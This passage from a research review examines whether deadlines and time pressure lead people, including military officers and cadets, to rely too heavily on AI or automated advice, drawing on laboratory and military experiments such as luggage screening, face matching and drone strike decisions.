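| 4 | 0.10 | 2.2 min | 20% |
| 5 | 0.10 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 0.04 | none | 0% |

Doubling the value of a minute from 2 to 4 cuts the check by three quarters, and a slightly higher value ends it altogether. An officer might also stop checking when time is no more valuable than before, after coming to believe that the tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time instead of 10. An observer who saw only that the checks had stopped could not tell whether the officer was busier or trusted the tool more.

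In the model, a more accurate tool saves time but does not reduce the share of errors that get through, as long as some checking is worthwhile. The share of products that still contain an error after the best check is c/(Lk), which does not depend on the tool's error rate, p. At a price of 2, that share is 4 per cent whether the tool errs 20 per cent of the time or 10, but the officer with the better tool checks for 9 minutes instead of 16.

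There is some evidence that people respond to costly delay in roughly this way. The experiments reported in *When time is money* made delay costly instead of setting a cut-off, and participants generally adapted well. They did less well when they had conflicting demands. Under this kind of time pressure, they earned a lower expected payoff when their goal was accuracy than when it was saving effort, perhaps because they lost more through delay than they gained from the extra care. Telling officers to be more careful without giving them more time could have a similar result.

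A cut-off limits the check, so by the formula an officer who would like 9.2 minutes but has 5 finds 39 per cent of errors. The formula simplifies real checking. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to notice some errors will miss them however long the check lasts. The model also leaves out good output that a hasty reviewer rejects.

A more serious objection is that the formula treats a shorter check as a choice. An officer can look over a paragraph without taking it in, and without having judged that a proper check would take too long. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that attention plays a central role in automation bias, that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

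### When a shorter check is a mistake

Where the model does apply, checking less can be reasonable. When a minute is valued at 5, an officer is right to approve every product without checking, even though one in ten is wrong. Some of those approvals will still be over-reliance, because the officer could have caught the error with the information at hand. The term applies to individual products, so a policy that is sensible for a whole day's work can still produce some over-reliance.

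But the formula gives a good answer only if the officer enters the right numbers. The officer in the last row of the table believes the tool errs 4 per cent of the time and doesn't check. If the true figure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 50 per product. The best check would reduce the total expected loss, including the officer's time, to about 38.

People often have poor information about error rates. Rastogi and colleagues told their participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but the predictions they showed them were right only 58.3 per cent of the time. The researchers created this gap on purpose, partly by reversing some correct predictions, but they note that a similar gap can arise when a system meets data unlike its training data. A targeting tool tested in one region could, for this reason, be less accurate than expected in another. With the table's values for L and k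 and a time penalty of 2 a minute, the stated error rate would justify a 13-minute check and the real one a 23-minute check.

Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had people command a naval force in a game, dividing five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on the attack and another how many to keep for defence. Players learned their final score only after a series of decisions, and they often blamed the wrong adviser for a bad result. The analysis covers only 26people, recruited as video game players, not officers. But a staff has a harder version of the same problem, because several tools may contribute to one plan and the outcome may not be clear for days. An officer who has stopped checking also stops finding errors,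 and may conclude from this that the tool is reliable.

An officer can also set L too low, because the loss usually falls on others, such as the battalion that receives a wrong travel time or the people living next to a misidentified target. If the officer counts only 200 of the 500 units of loss, the first minute of checking seems to be worth 2 units instead of 5, and if that minute is worth 2 units elsewhere, the officer sees no gain in checking. In the bus experiment, participants under no time pressure moved 44.4 per cent of the way to the right answer when they lost points for inaccuracy and 30.0 per cent when they did not. The comparison with officers is limited, because those points were worth a fraction of a cent and most officers care about the people their orders affect. Delay can also harm other people, and a reviewer who would be blamed for a bad strike but not for leaving troops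 under fire has a reason to check for too long.

An unnecessary deadline can affect checking in the same way as a wrong estimate of the error rate. An officer who mistakes a briefing schedule for an enemy deadline may value time at 5 when 2 would be right, and skip a nine-minute check that was worth doing. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Managerial Decision Making* (2020), a research poster, proposes that how people cope depends on how much less time they think they have than they need. If so, a commander who says plainly which deadlines can move might get more checking without moving any of them.

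Removing a deadline may not be enough to make people check again. In one of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, 159 people solved logic puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with a timer on the screen in alternate blocks. People who started without the timer behaved differently once it appeared, but their behaviour changed little when it was removed. They may have kept a hurried habit, or they may simply have settled on a way of doing the puzzles. A twenty-minute session is too short to show how long either would last in a headquarters.

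## Laboratory experiments on automated advice under time pressure

In a typical experiment, people do a task with an automated aid under different time limits, and the experimenters compare their decisions with the aid's advice. The experimenters know which advice was wrong, so they can measure reliance and the acceptance of wrong advice separately. Some report only people's accuracy with the aid, which can hide changes in both measures.

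In the worse outcome under a tight deadline, the officer in the earlier invented example accepted nine wrong recommendations out of 100 instead of four, and 80 right ones instead of 70. If these were yes-or-no questions, the officer would still get more answers right, 81 instead of 76.

### When a deadline improves the use of an aid

Some earlier experiments found a benefit of this kind. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those with less time were more likely to depend on the aid, and they did better as a result when it was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar 2009 finding by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time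 pressure, people tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid alone. Those with enough time were showing algorithm aversion, and a deadline gave people less opportunity to overrule good advice.

Later experiments did not reproduce this benefit. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit hurt only those working alone. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

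Rieger and Manzey also studied checking more directly, using a simulated medical task, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Participants looked for target letters in an image, and the researchers used their mouse movements to track how much of it they searched. Time pressure made participants worse at detecting targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under time pressure and also searched less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking thoroughly.

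People under time pressure also search less when they have no aid, so a shorter search does not by itself show that they rely more on the aid. To show greater reliance, a deadline would have to reduce searching more among people with an aid than among people without one.

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which uses the person's first estimate (I), the advice (A) and the final estimate (F):

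weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If an intelligence officer first estimates an enemy force at 400 soldiers, a tool estimates 600 and the officer settles on 500, the weight is 100/200, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if the officer adopts it completely. It is negative if the officer moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if the officer goes beyond it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a variant of this measure with 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's prediction on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The predictions, including the mistakes, came from a working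 AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The variant always gives a value between 0 and 1:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted each final estimate from the specialist's own earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the specialist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

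The variant ignores the direction of a change. If the intelligence officer lowers an estimate from 400 to 300 after seeing the tool's 600, the first formula gives −0.5 but the second gives 0.25, as if the officer had partly followed the advice. The variant also counts random variation as reliance. A specialist who ignored the AI would still rarely give the same estimate two weeks later, and any difference would raise the score. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could account for part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54. Extra variation in the first estimates could also make the regression overestimate the weight specialists gave the AI. The specialists probably did rely on the AI more under the countdown, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

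A weight of about 0.5 is not necessarily too high either. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) also reports that time pressure increased specialists' reliance on AI. Both papers have the same number of specialists, task, number of images and two-week gap, so they appear to analyse one experiment and count as one piece of evidence. The 2024 paper examines confirmation bias, here meaning that specialists followed the AI more closely when its advice matched their own earlier mistake. The countdown weakened this tendency, even though it increased reliance overall.

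### Whether people accept more wrong advice

The pathologists' greater reliance did not lead them to accept wrong advice more often. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. They counted cases in which a pathologist's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side when a wrong AI prediction was shown. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7 per cent, both with and without the countdown.

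The resulting answers missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, which varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

Among these studies, Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest rise in accepted mistakes. In their puzzles, participants prescribed medicine to a fictional alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a less effective one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance when it matched an AI recommendation that was not the best medicine. The screen showed everything participants needed to find a better answer.

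In the first experiment, 159 people solved puzzles both with and without a timer. When advice was shown at the start of a puzzle, over-reliance, meaning acceptance of flawed recommendations, was 51 per cent without the timer and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Hurried habits may have carried over into the blocks without a timer, so a second experiment gave 316 people either a timer throughout or none. The timer suggested 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut anyone off. Over-reliance on advice shown at the start was 41 per cent without the timer and 59 per cent with it, a statistically significant difference. About 40 in every 100 recommendations were flawed, and participants accepted roughly 24 of those with the timer and 16 without it.

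Participants in the second experiment also benefited more from the AI when they were hurried. When advice was shown first, their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Measuring only the accuracy of people with AI would therefore make the deadline appear to have little effect.

The over-reliance figure counts accepting a less effective medicine the same as accepting a wrong one, although a participant may reasonably take an adequate answer and move on to the next patient. It may also include participants who would have reached the same flawed answer without the AI.

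These averages combine people who used the AI differently. A participant's over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted whether they would over-rely in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied. The group that over-relied less scored higher than both the people without AI and the AI alone, with or without the timer. The other group did not consistently outscore both.

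In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. The lower accuracy could mean that they accepted more wrong advice or that they rejected more good advice, so the result does not establish that over-reliance rose.

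Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, meaning how much the aid shows about the basis for its advice. More transparency helped people use the advice accurately and increased their trust in the aid, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. One likely reason is that people need time to take in an explanation.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how much people relied on automated advice and how often they accepted its mistakes. They showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair was the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

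Participants changed their decision on 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and on 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds. The system also improved their accuracy most in the 2-second condition. But their final accuracy was only 77.6 to 79.8 per cent across the three conditions, while accepting every answer from the system would have given them 92.3 per cent.

Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in accepted errors as time got shorter, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the system made only two errors in each time condition. On those trials, wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent in the 2-second condition, 45 per cent in the 5-second condition and 31 per cent in the 10-second condition. The researchers had predicted a difference in this direction but could not rule out chance.

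The faces also disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh advice against a fading impression, whereas an officer checking a target nomination can usually reopen the image. Without that option, participants' confidence predicted whether they would switch better than the quality of the advice did. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30 per cent of trials where it was right and 33 per cent where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7 per cent of trials in both cases.

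### When pressure does not increase reliance

Another luggage experiment found no sign that people relied on an aid more when they had less time. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Participants used a mouse to uncover a small part of the image at a time, so the researchers could record how much each person had seen. For half of the images, participants had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time.

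The group with less time was right on 83.7 per cent of images and the other group on 90.4 per cent. The hurried group also uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. The aid led people to stop searching these bags sooner, and it lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent. But its effects on accuracy, speed and the amount of searching were about the same under both time limits. Rieger and colleagues inferred reliance from these measures and did not report how often people agreed with the aid, so they could have missed a small increase in reliance under the shorter limit.

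More pressure can even reduce reliance. *Decision aid reliance* (2011) tested 403 students under one of four levels of pressure to perform, with an aid that was right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Reliance rose with pressure to a peak, after which more pressure could reduce it. The exact position of each peak is uncertain because there were about 20 students for each combination of pressure and reliability. Pressure to perform is also a broader idea than a deadline. If time pressure works in a similar way, an experiment that compares only two time limits could find a rise, a fall or no change in reliance, depending on where the limits lie relative to the peak.

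The effect of a deadline may also depend on which part of the task it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. Giving people less time before the first decision did not consistently increase reliance, and giving them less time to revise usually reduced it. People need time to change an answer they have already given, so a deadline at that point favours the original answer.

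Lack of sleep is common in headquarters. Unlike lack of time, it led to more checking in an experiment with 32 engineering students in Berlin. The students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, once during the day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The experimenters had warned them to check each diagnosis against the system's readings. The students looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed at night and 92 per cent during the day, and spent 22.7 seconds on the check at night and 19.6 during the day.

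Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 at night. Those who accepted it during the day had looked at about 62 per cent of the necessary readings on average, while those who caught it had looked at all of them. The experimenters suggest that tired people took more care because they knew they were more likely to make mistakes.

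The students took this extra care at night but responded more slowly to a side task. They were also free to spend another three seconds on each diagnosis. A tired officer whose order is due in ten minutes may want to be just as careful but not have the time.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how severe the time limits were. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people with no time limit took 5 to 6 seconds to match a pair of faces, so a 2-second view was a severe limit and a 10-second view was hardly a limit. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the group with 10 seconds took an average of about 3 seconds to find a weapon and 6.5 seconds to decide correctly that there was none. A 5-second limit therefore gave many people enough time when the bag contained a weapon. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more reliance because their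 much tighter limits may have forced people to depend on the aid.

Whether it is a good idea to rely more on the aid also depends on how reliable it is. Rieger and colleagues point out that their participants were more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to follow it more closely. This explanation fits the group with 10 seconds better than the hurried group, whose average accuracy of 83.7 per cent was slightly below the aid's 85 per cent. On a measure of the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, the hurried group scored 1.96 and the aid alone scored 2.59. The hurried group could have gained by relying on the aid more, but the experimenters had told them only that it might make mistakes, not how often.

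The results also depend on when people see the advice. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage task, an aid kept the shorter time limit from hurting performance only when its advice came after people's own inspection. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 points when people answered first. Hurried people who see the advice first can accept it without doing the task, while those who must answer first have their own opinion to compare with it, though a poor one if time was short.

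Finally, people make more mistakes of their own when they have less time, which gives them more reason to switch to the aid's answer. Take a yes-or-no question where the person is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, and assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the aid is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

In the earlier invented example, a system that is right 88 per cent of the time advises an officer who is right 95 per cent of the time with an hour to decide and 70 per cent with ten minutes. When the two disagree, the system is right in 28 per cent of cases if the officer had an hour and 76 per cent if the officer had ten minutes.

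Switching also means accepting more wrong advice. The system is wrong in 12 out of 100 cases. An officer who has an hour and keeps their own answers makes the same mistake as the system in fewer than one of those 12 cases on average. With only ten minutes, an officer who always switches accepts all 12 mistakes but still gets 88 answers right, 18 more than they would alone.

Hua and colleagues give a similar explanation for the extra switching in their experiment. Their averages imply that participants' first answers were wrong on about 37 per cent of trials after 2 seconds and 32 per cent after 10 seconds. The number of changed decisions equalled 48 per cent of the number of wrong first answers after 2 seconds and 46 per cent after 10 seconds. This comparison is rough, because some people changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it suggests that participants switched more after 2 seconds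 largely because they had made more mistakes, not because they deferred to the system much more readily.

### Reliance and wrong advice scored separately

Five of the comparisons in the table measured how often people accepted wrong advice under different time limits. The rate rose clearly in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment and in the earlier study by Rastogi and colleagues, while the other three comparisons showed no significant or visible rise. Each experiment defines acceptance differently, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows. A dash marks a question that the result does not answer.

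| Experiment | Less pressure → more pressure | Reliance | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone targets, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* | More time → less time | Rose | – |
| Luggage, Rieger and Manzey | 9 s → 4.5 s | – | – |
| Letter search, Rieger and Manzey | More time → less time | Less searching, which may mean more reliance | – |
| Luggage, Rieger and colleagues | 10 s → 5 s | No sign of a rise | – |
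| Uninhabited vehicles, Tatasciore and Loft | 25 s → 12 s | – | Less accurate use of advice, which may include more acceptance |
| Student performance, Rastogi and colleagues | 25 s → 10 s | – | Rose from 33% to 52% |
| Puzzles, same people with and without a timer, Swaroop and colleagues | No timer → timer | – | 51% to 56%, not significant |
| Puzzles, separate groups, Swaroop and colleagues | No timer → timer | – | Rose from 41% to 59% |
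| Tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues | No countdown → 10 s | Rose from 0.48 to 0.54 | 19 of 280 in both conditions |
| Faces, Hua and colleagues | 10 s → 2 s | Changed decisions rose from 14.8% to 17.7% | No significant rise, with two errors per condition |
| Pressure to perform, *Decision aid reliance* | Four rising levels | Reached a peak, then could fall | – |
| Life-support faults after sleep loss | Rested → awake over 20 hours | Fell, with more checking | Fell from 7 of 16 people to 1 of 16 |

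## Experiments with military tasks and military personnel

### Matching missiles to missions against the clock

In most of the civilian experiments, participants made one quick judgement at a time. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, gave participants a small planning problem instead. They had to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles, carried on several ships, to a list of strike missions. A plan was valid only if each assigned missile had the navigation equipment and type of warhead its mission required. There were more missions than missiles, so no plan could cover them all. The better plans covered the high-priority missions, with missiles that were likely to hit and came from ships due back in port soon.

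Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the software for one. The software always followed the two rules but used few other criteria, so its plan was usually valid without being the best available.

Each participant planned two strikes. For one, they had five minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. The other also began with a five-minute limit, but after three and a half minutes a message from central command reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants a minute and a half to rework the plan.

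Boussemart and colleagues analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They called on the software more often in the strike with the late message, which doubled the odds of a higher number of calls (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). In the first three and a half minutes, when the two strikes were alike, the number of calls did not differ significantly, so the late message probably caused the increase. But the message both shortened the time and gave people a second plan to make, and they might have asked the software for that plan even without time pressure.

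The researchers also logged mouse actions to see whether people changed how they solved the problem. Three sequences made up about 85 per cent of all interactions, and only one involved calling the software. None became significantly more or less common under time pressure, though an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a moderate shift. Overall scores did not differ significantly either. The time pressure may have been too mild to lower them, or the software may have offset its effect.

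The interviews afterwards suggest that a deadline can also keep people from using a tool. Several participants said they should have used the software after the new orders arrived but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use it because they knew its plans were not optimal and believed they could do better by hand. One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the software's plan as good enough. People who worked this way changed little under pressure. The best score under time pressure came from a participant who trusted the software, used it after the new orders arrived and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

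This is evidence that people rely on a tool more under time pressure, although the experiment counted only requests for a plan, not how much of each plan people kept. The experiment could not test whether people accept wrong advice, because the software never proposed an invalid plan.

### Strike decisions in 4 or 15 seconds

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) varied the time limit on the same task in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 36 cadets and officers (average age 26) at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each participant played a drone operator deciding whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risks to civilians, friendly troops and infrastructure. Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They made some decisions alone and others with an AI, which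 gave its recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, with enemies present and no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and others clearly ruled one out. In a third group, which the researchers call "Moral" trials, an attack would bring a military advantage but could seriously harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could lead to the loss of friendly troops.

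Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the clear cases for attack, 1.8 per cent of the clear cases against it and 60.3 per cent of the Moral trials. Salatino and colleagues report only one influence on attack rates, the type of scenario. They had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but an attack rate is a poor test of this. If an AI recommends attack half the time and restraint the other half, people who follow it more closely may attack no more often overall. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants agreed with the AI, how often it was wrong or how often participants ran out of time, in which case the next scenario began.

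The effects on participants' sense of responsibility were clearer. After each decision, participants saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide to 70.8 with 4 seconds, with a larger fall in the Moral trials, from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences were statistically significant.

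Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time pressure as evidence that it may lead to over-reliance. However, a lower responsibility rating does not show that anyone checked less, and the changes were small. The fall of 6.1 points with the AI is about 3 per cent of the scale. In the earlier model of checking time, an officer who gave 3 per cent less weight to the harm from an error would shorten a nine-minute check by about 18 seconds. Applying the model this way assumes that officers who feel less responsible give less weight to harm, which is a guess.

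*Split-Second Decisions*, a later preprint on the same drone task, tests over-reliance more directly by having the AI sometimes make obviously wrong suggestions. Cadets and officers were more likely to make these wrong or morally questionable choices with the AI than without it. This effect did not increase under time pressure, and time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions. Participants again felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially with little time, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it gave wrong advice.

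The two Belgian papers may not be independent, so it is safer to count them as one body of evidence. For the preprint, five officers first rated 128 situations, and the researchers kept 15 clear cases for attack and 15 against. Five other officers then judged the 55 hardest situations, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The 2025 paper also has 15 scenarios of each type and the same kind of participant. Unlike the preprint, it does not mention deliberately wrong suggestions, so the preprint may come from a separate round of testing, but some or all of the participants could be the same.

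The participants chose to attack 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five officers who had judged the hard cases. If the scenarios are the same, the participants were much more willing to attack than the officers. Experience, the time limit or the very small number of officers might explain the difference.

### Why the missing effect is weak evidence

A finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. The preprint's abstract gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error for this result, so the best available guide to the experiment's size is the 2025 paper, which had 36 participants.

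The quantity of interest is a difference between differences. For each participant, take the extra errors made with the AI at 4 seconds and subtract the extra errors made with the AI at 15 seconds. Let s be the standard deviation of this number across people and n the number of people. The average that the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, is roughly

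d = 2.8 × s / √n.

If s is 25 percentage points, an invented but plausible value, then d is about 12 points for 36 people. In the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, a timer raised over-reliance by 8 points among people who answered before seeing the advice. An experiment with 36 people would miss a rise of 8 points about half the time. It would take nearly 200 people to detect a rise of 5 points as reliably as 36 people would detect a rise of 12.

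The kind of error matters too, because a deadline should do most harm when an error takes time to find, for example when staff must search a message queue for the drone report that contradicts an AI summary. In the Belgian experiment, the wrong suggestions were obvious and the scenario included the facts that contradicted them. Participants in the 2025 paper also got nearly all of the clear cases right, even though half of their blocks allowed only 4 seconds, and people who can still answer correctly by themselves have little reason to rely on an adviser.

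The comparison condition also involved time pressure. The scenarios combined the importance of the target, the risk and likely number of civilian casualties, possible damage to infrastructure, possible losses among friendly troops and the consequences of doing nothing. Most people would want more than 15 seconds to weigh these, so the experiment may have compared severe with moderate time pressure.

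A brigade staff with two and a half hours to test a plan has more than 2,000 times as long as a participant with 4 seconds. Its officers can use that time to open the original reports, telephone the unit that wrote them, request another drone flight or ask a colleague to redo a calculation. Cutting the time to 30 minutes rules out some of these checks. Participants in the drone task could do none of them in either 4 or 15 seconds, so the shorter limit did not take any away. The experiment is closer to air defence, or to reviewing a long list of targets at a few seconds each.

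### How military personnel treat advice when time is not the question

Other experiments show how military personnel respond to AI advice in general, which provides a baseline for judging what a deadline might add. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They gave a first answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either well tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

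In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Considering only wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing, but the level of testing made almost no difference to the public.

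Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores counts against this explanation, but a score based on five aircraft is only a rough measure of skill.

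Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often cadets in the same experiment rejected correct AI advice, which they put at 44.4 per cent of trials. That rate would suggest strong algorithm aversion, but the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. The researchers describe it as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 520 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 516. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI had confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

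The time limit in this experiment was either 10 or 7 seconds. The researchers varied it together with how much of the aircraft was visible and did not report its separate effect, so the West Point results do not show whether a shorter deadline makes cadets more deferential.

The strongest evidence of reluctance to follow AI comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, according to Shereshevsky (2026) in *The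 Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. But comparing two sources does not show how well people check either of them. For example, if participants approved 70 per cent of bad strikes proposed by human officers and 60 per cent of those proposed by the AI, they would be more sceptical of the AI but would still approve most of its mistakes. If the human source is more accurate, preferring it is reasonable and is not aversion in the sense used here.

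Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions varying the time available. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, and the result seems to conflict with wartime reports of very quick approvals in Gaza. The effect of the extra detail could also depend on the deadline, since people need time to read it.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, such as what the person was holding, and some labels were wrong. The trainees made much the same choices whether the labels were right,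 wrong or absent. The researchers suggest this was because the trainees were confident enough in what they could see for themselves. The experiment did not compare different time limits.

This confidence may not carry over to a headquarters. A trainee can see whether a person on the screen is holding a rifle or a camera, but an intelligence officer who reads that a tank battalion is north of a river has to find and open other sources to verify it, and a deadline leaves less time to do so.

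### Workload is not the same as a deadline

Officers under time pressure are usually also busy with several tasks. In a US Army study of the strain of multitasking, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, an aviator had to monitor systems, answer radio calls, track a target and manage resources at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks. The aviators could switch it on either on their own initiative or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped.

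Participants were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The average rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. This fits the idea that people under strain hand more work to a machine, but the researchers only observed the ratings. Difficult moments may have both raised the ratings and made the automation more useful.

The researchers did control the order of easy and hard periods within a trial, but the order made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. This was a weak test of workload, because both orders mixed easy and hard periods. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable also made no significant difference. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have regarded both levels as good enough. If officers react in the same way, those in a busy headquarters could use a tool that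 is wrong three times in ten as much as one that is wrong once in ten.

The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, so officers' stated trust in an AI tool may also be a poor guide to how they use it. Using the automation improved the aviators' scores but did not lower their workload ratings. The researchers think the aviators kept watching the automation after handing it a task. If so, the strain did not stop them from supervising it, but the experiment did not measure supervision directly. The trials all lasted about the same time, and the study did not vary the time allowed for each task.

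### From a cadet at a screen to a staff at work

These experiments give little reason to think that military people defer to AI simply because it is AI. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of a similar age, the Israeli personnel preferred human sources, and the Australian trainees apparently ignored the labels. The Belgian cadets and officers, however, accepted some obviously wrong advice. Only the Belgian experiments varied the time limit for military personnel while keeping the task the same. They showed no sign that less time made over-reliance worse, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

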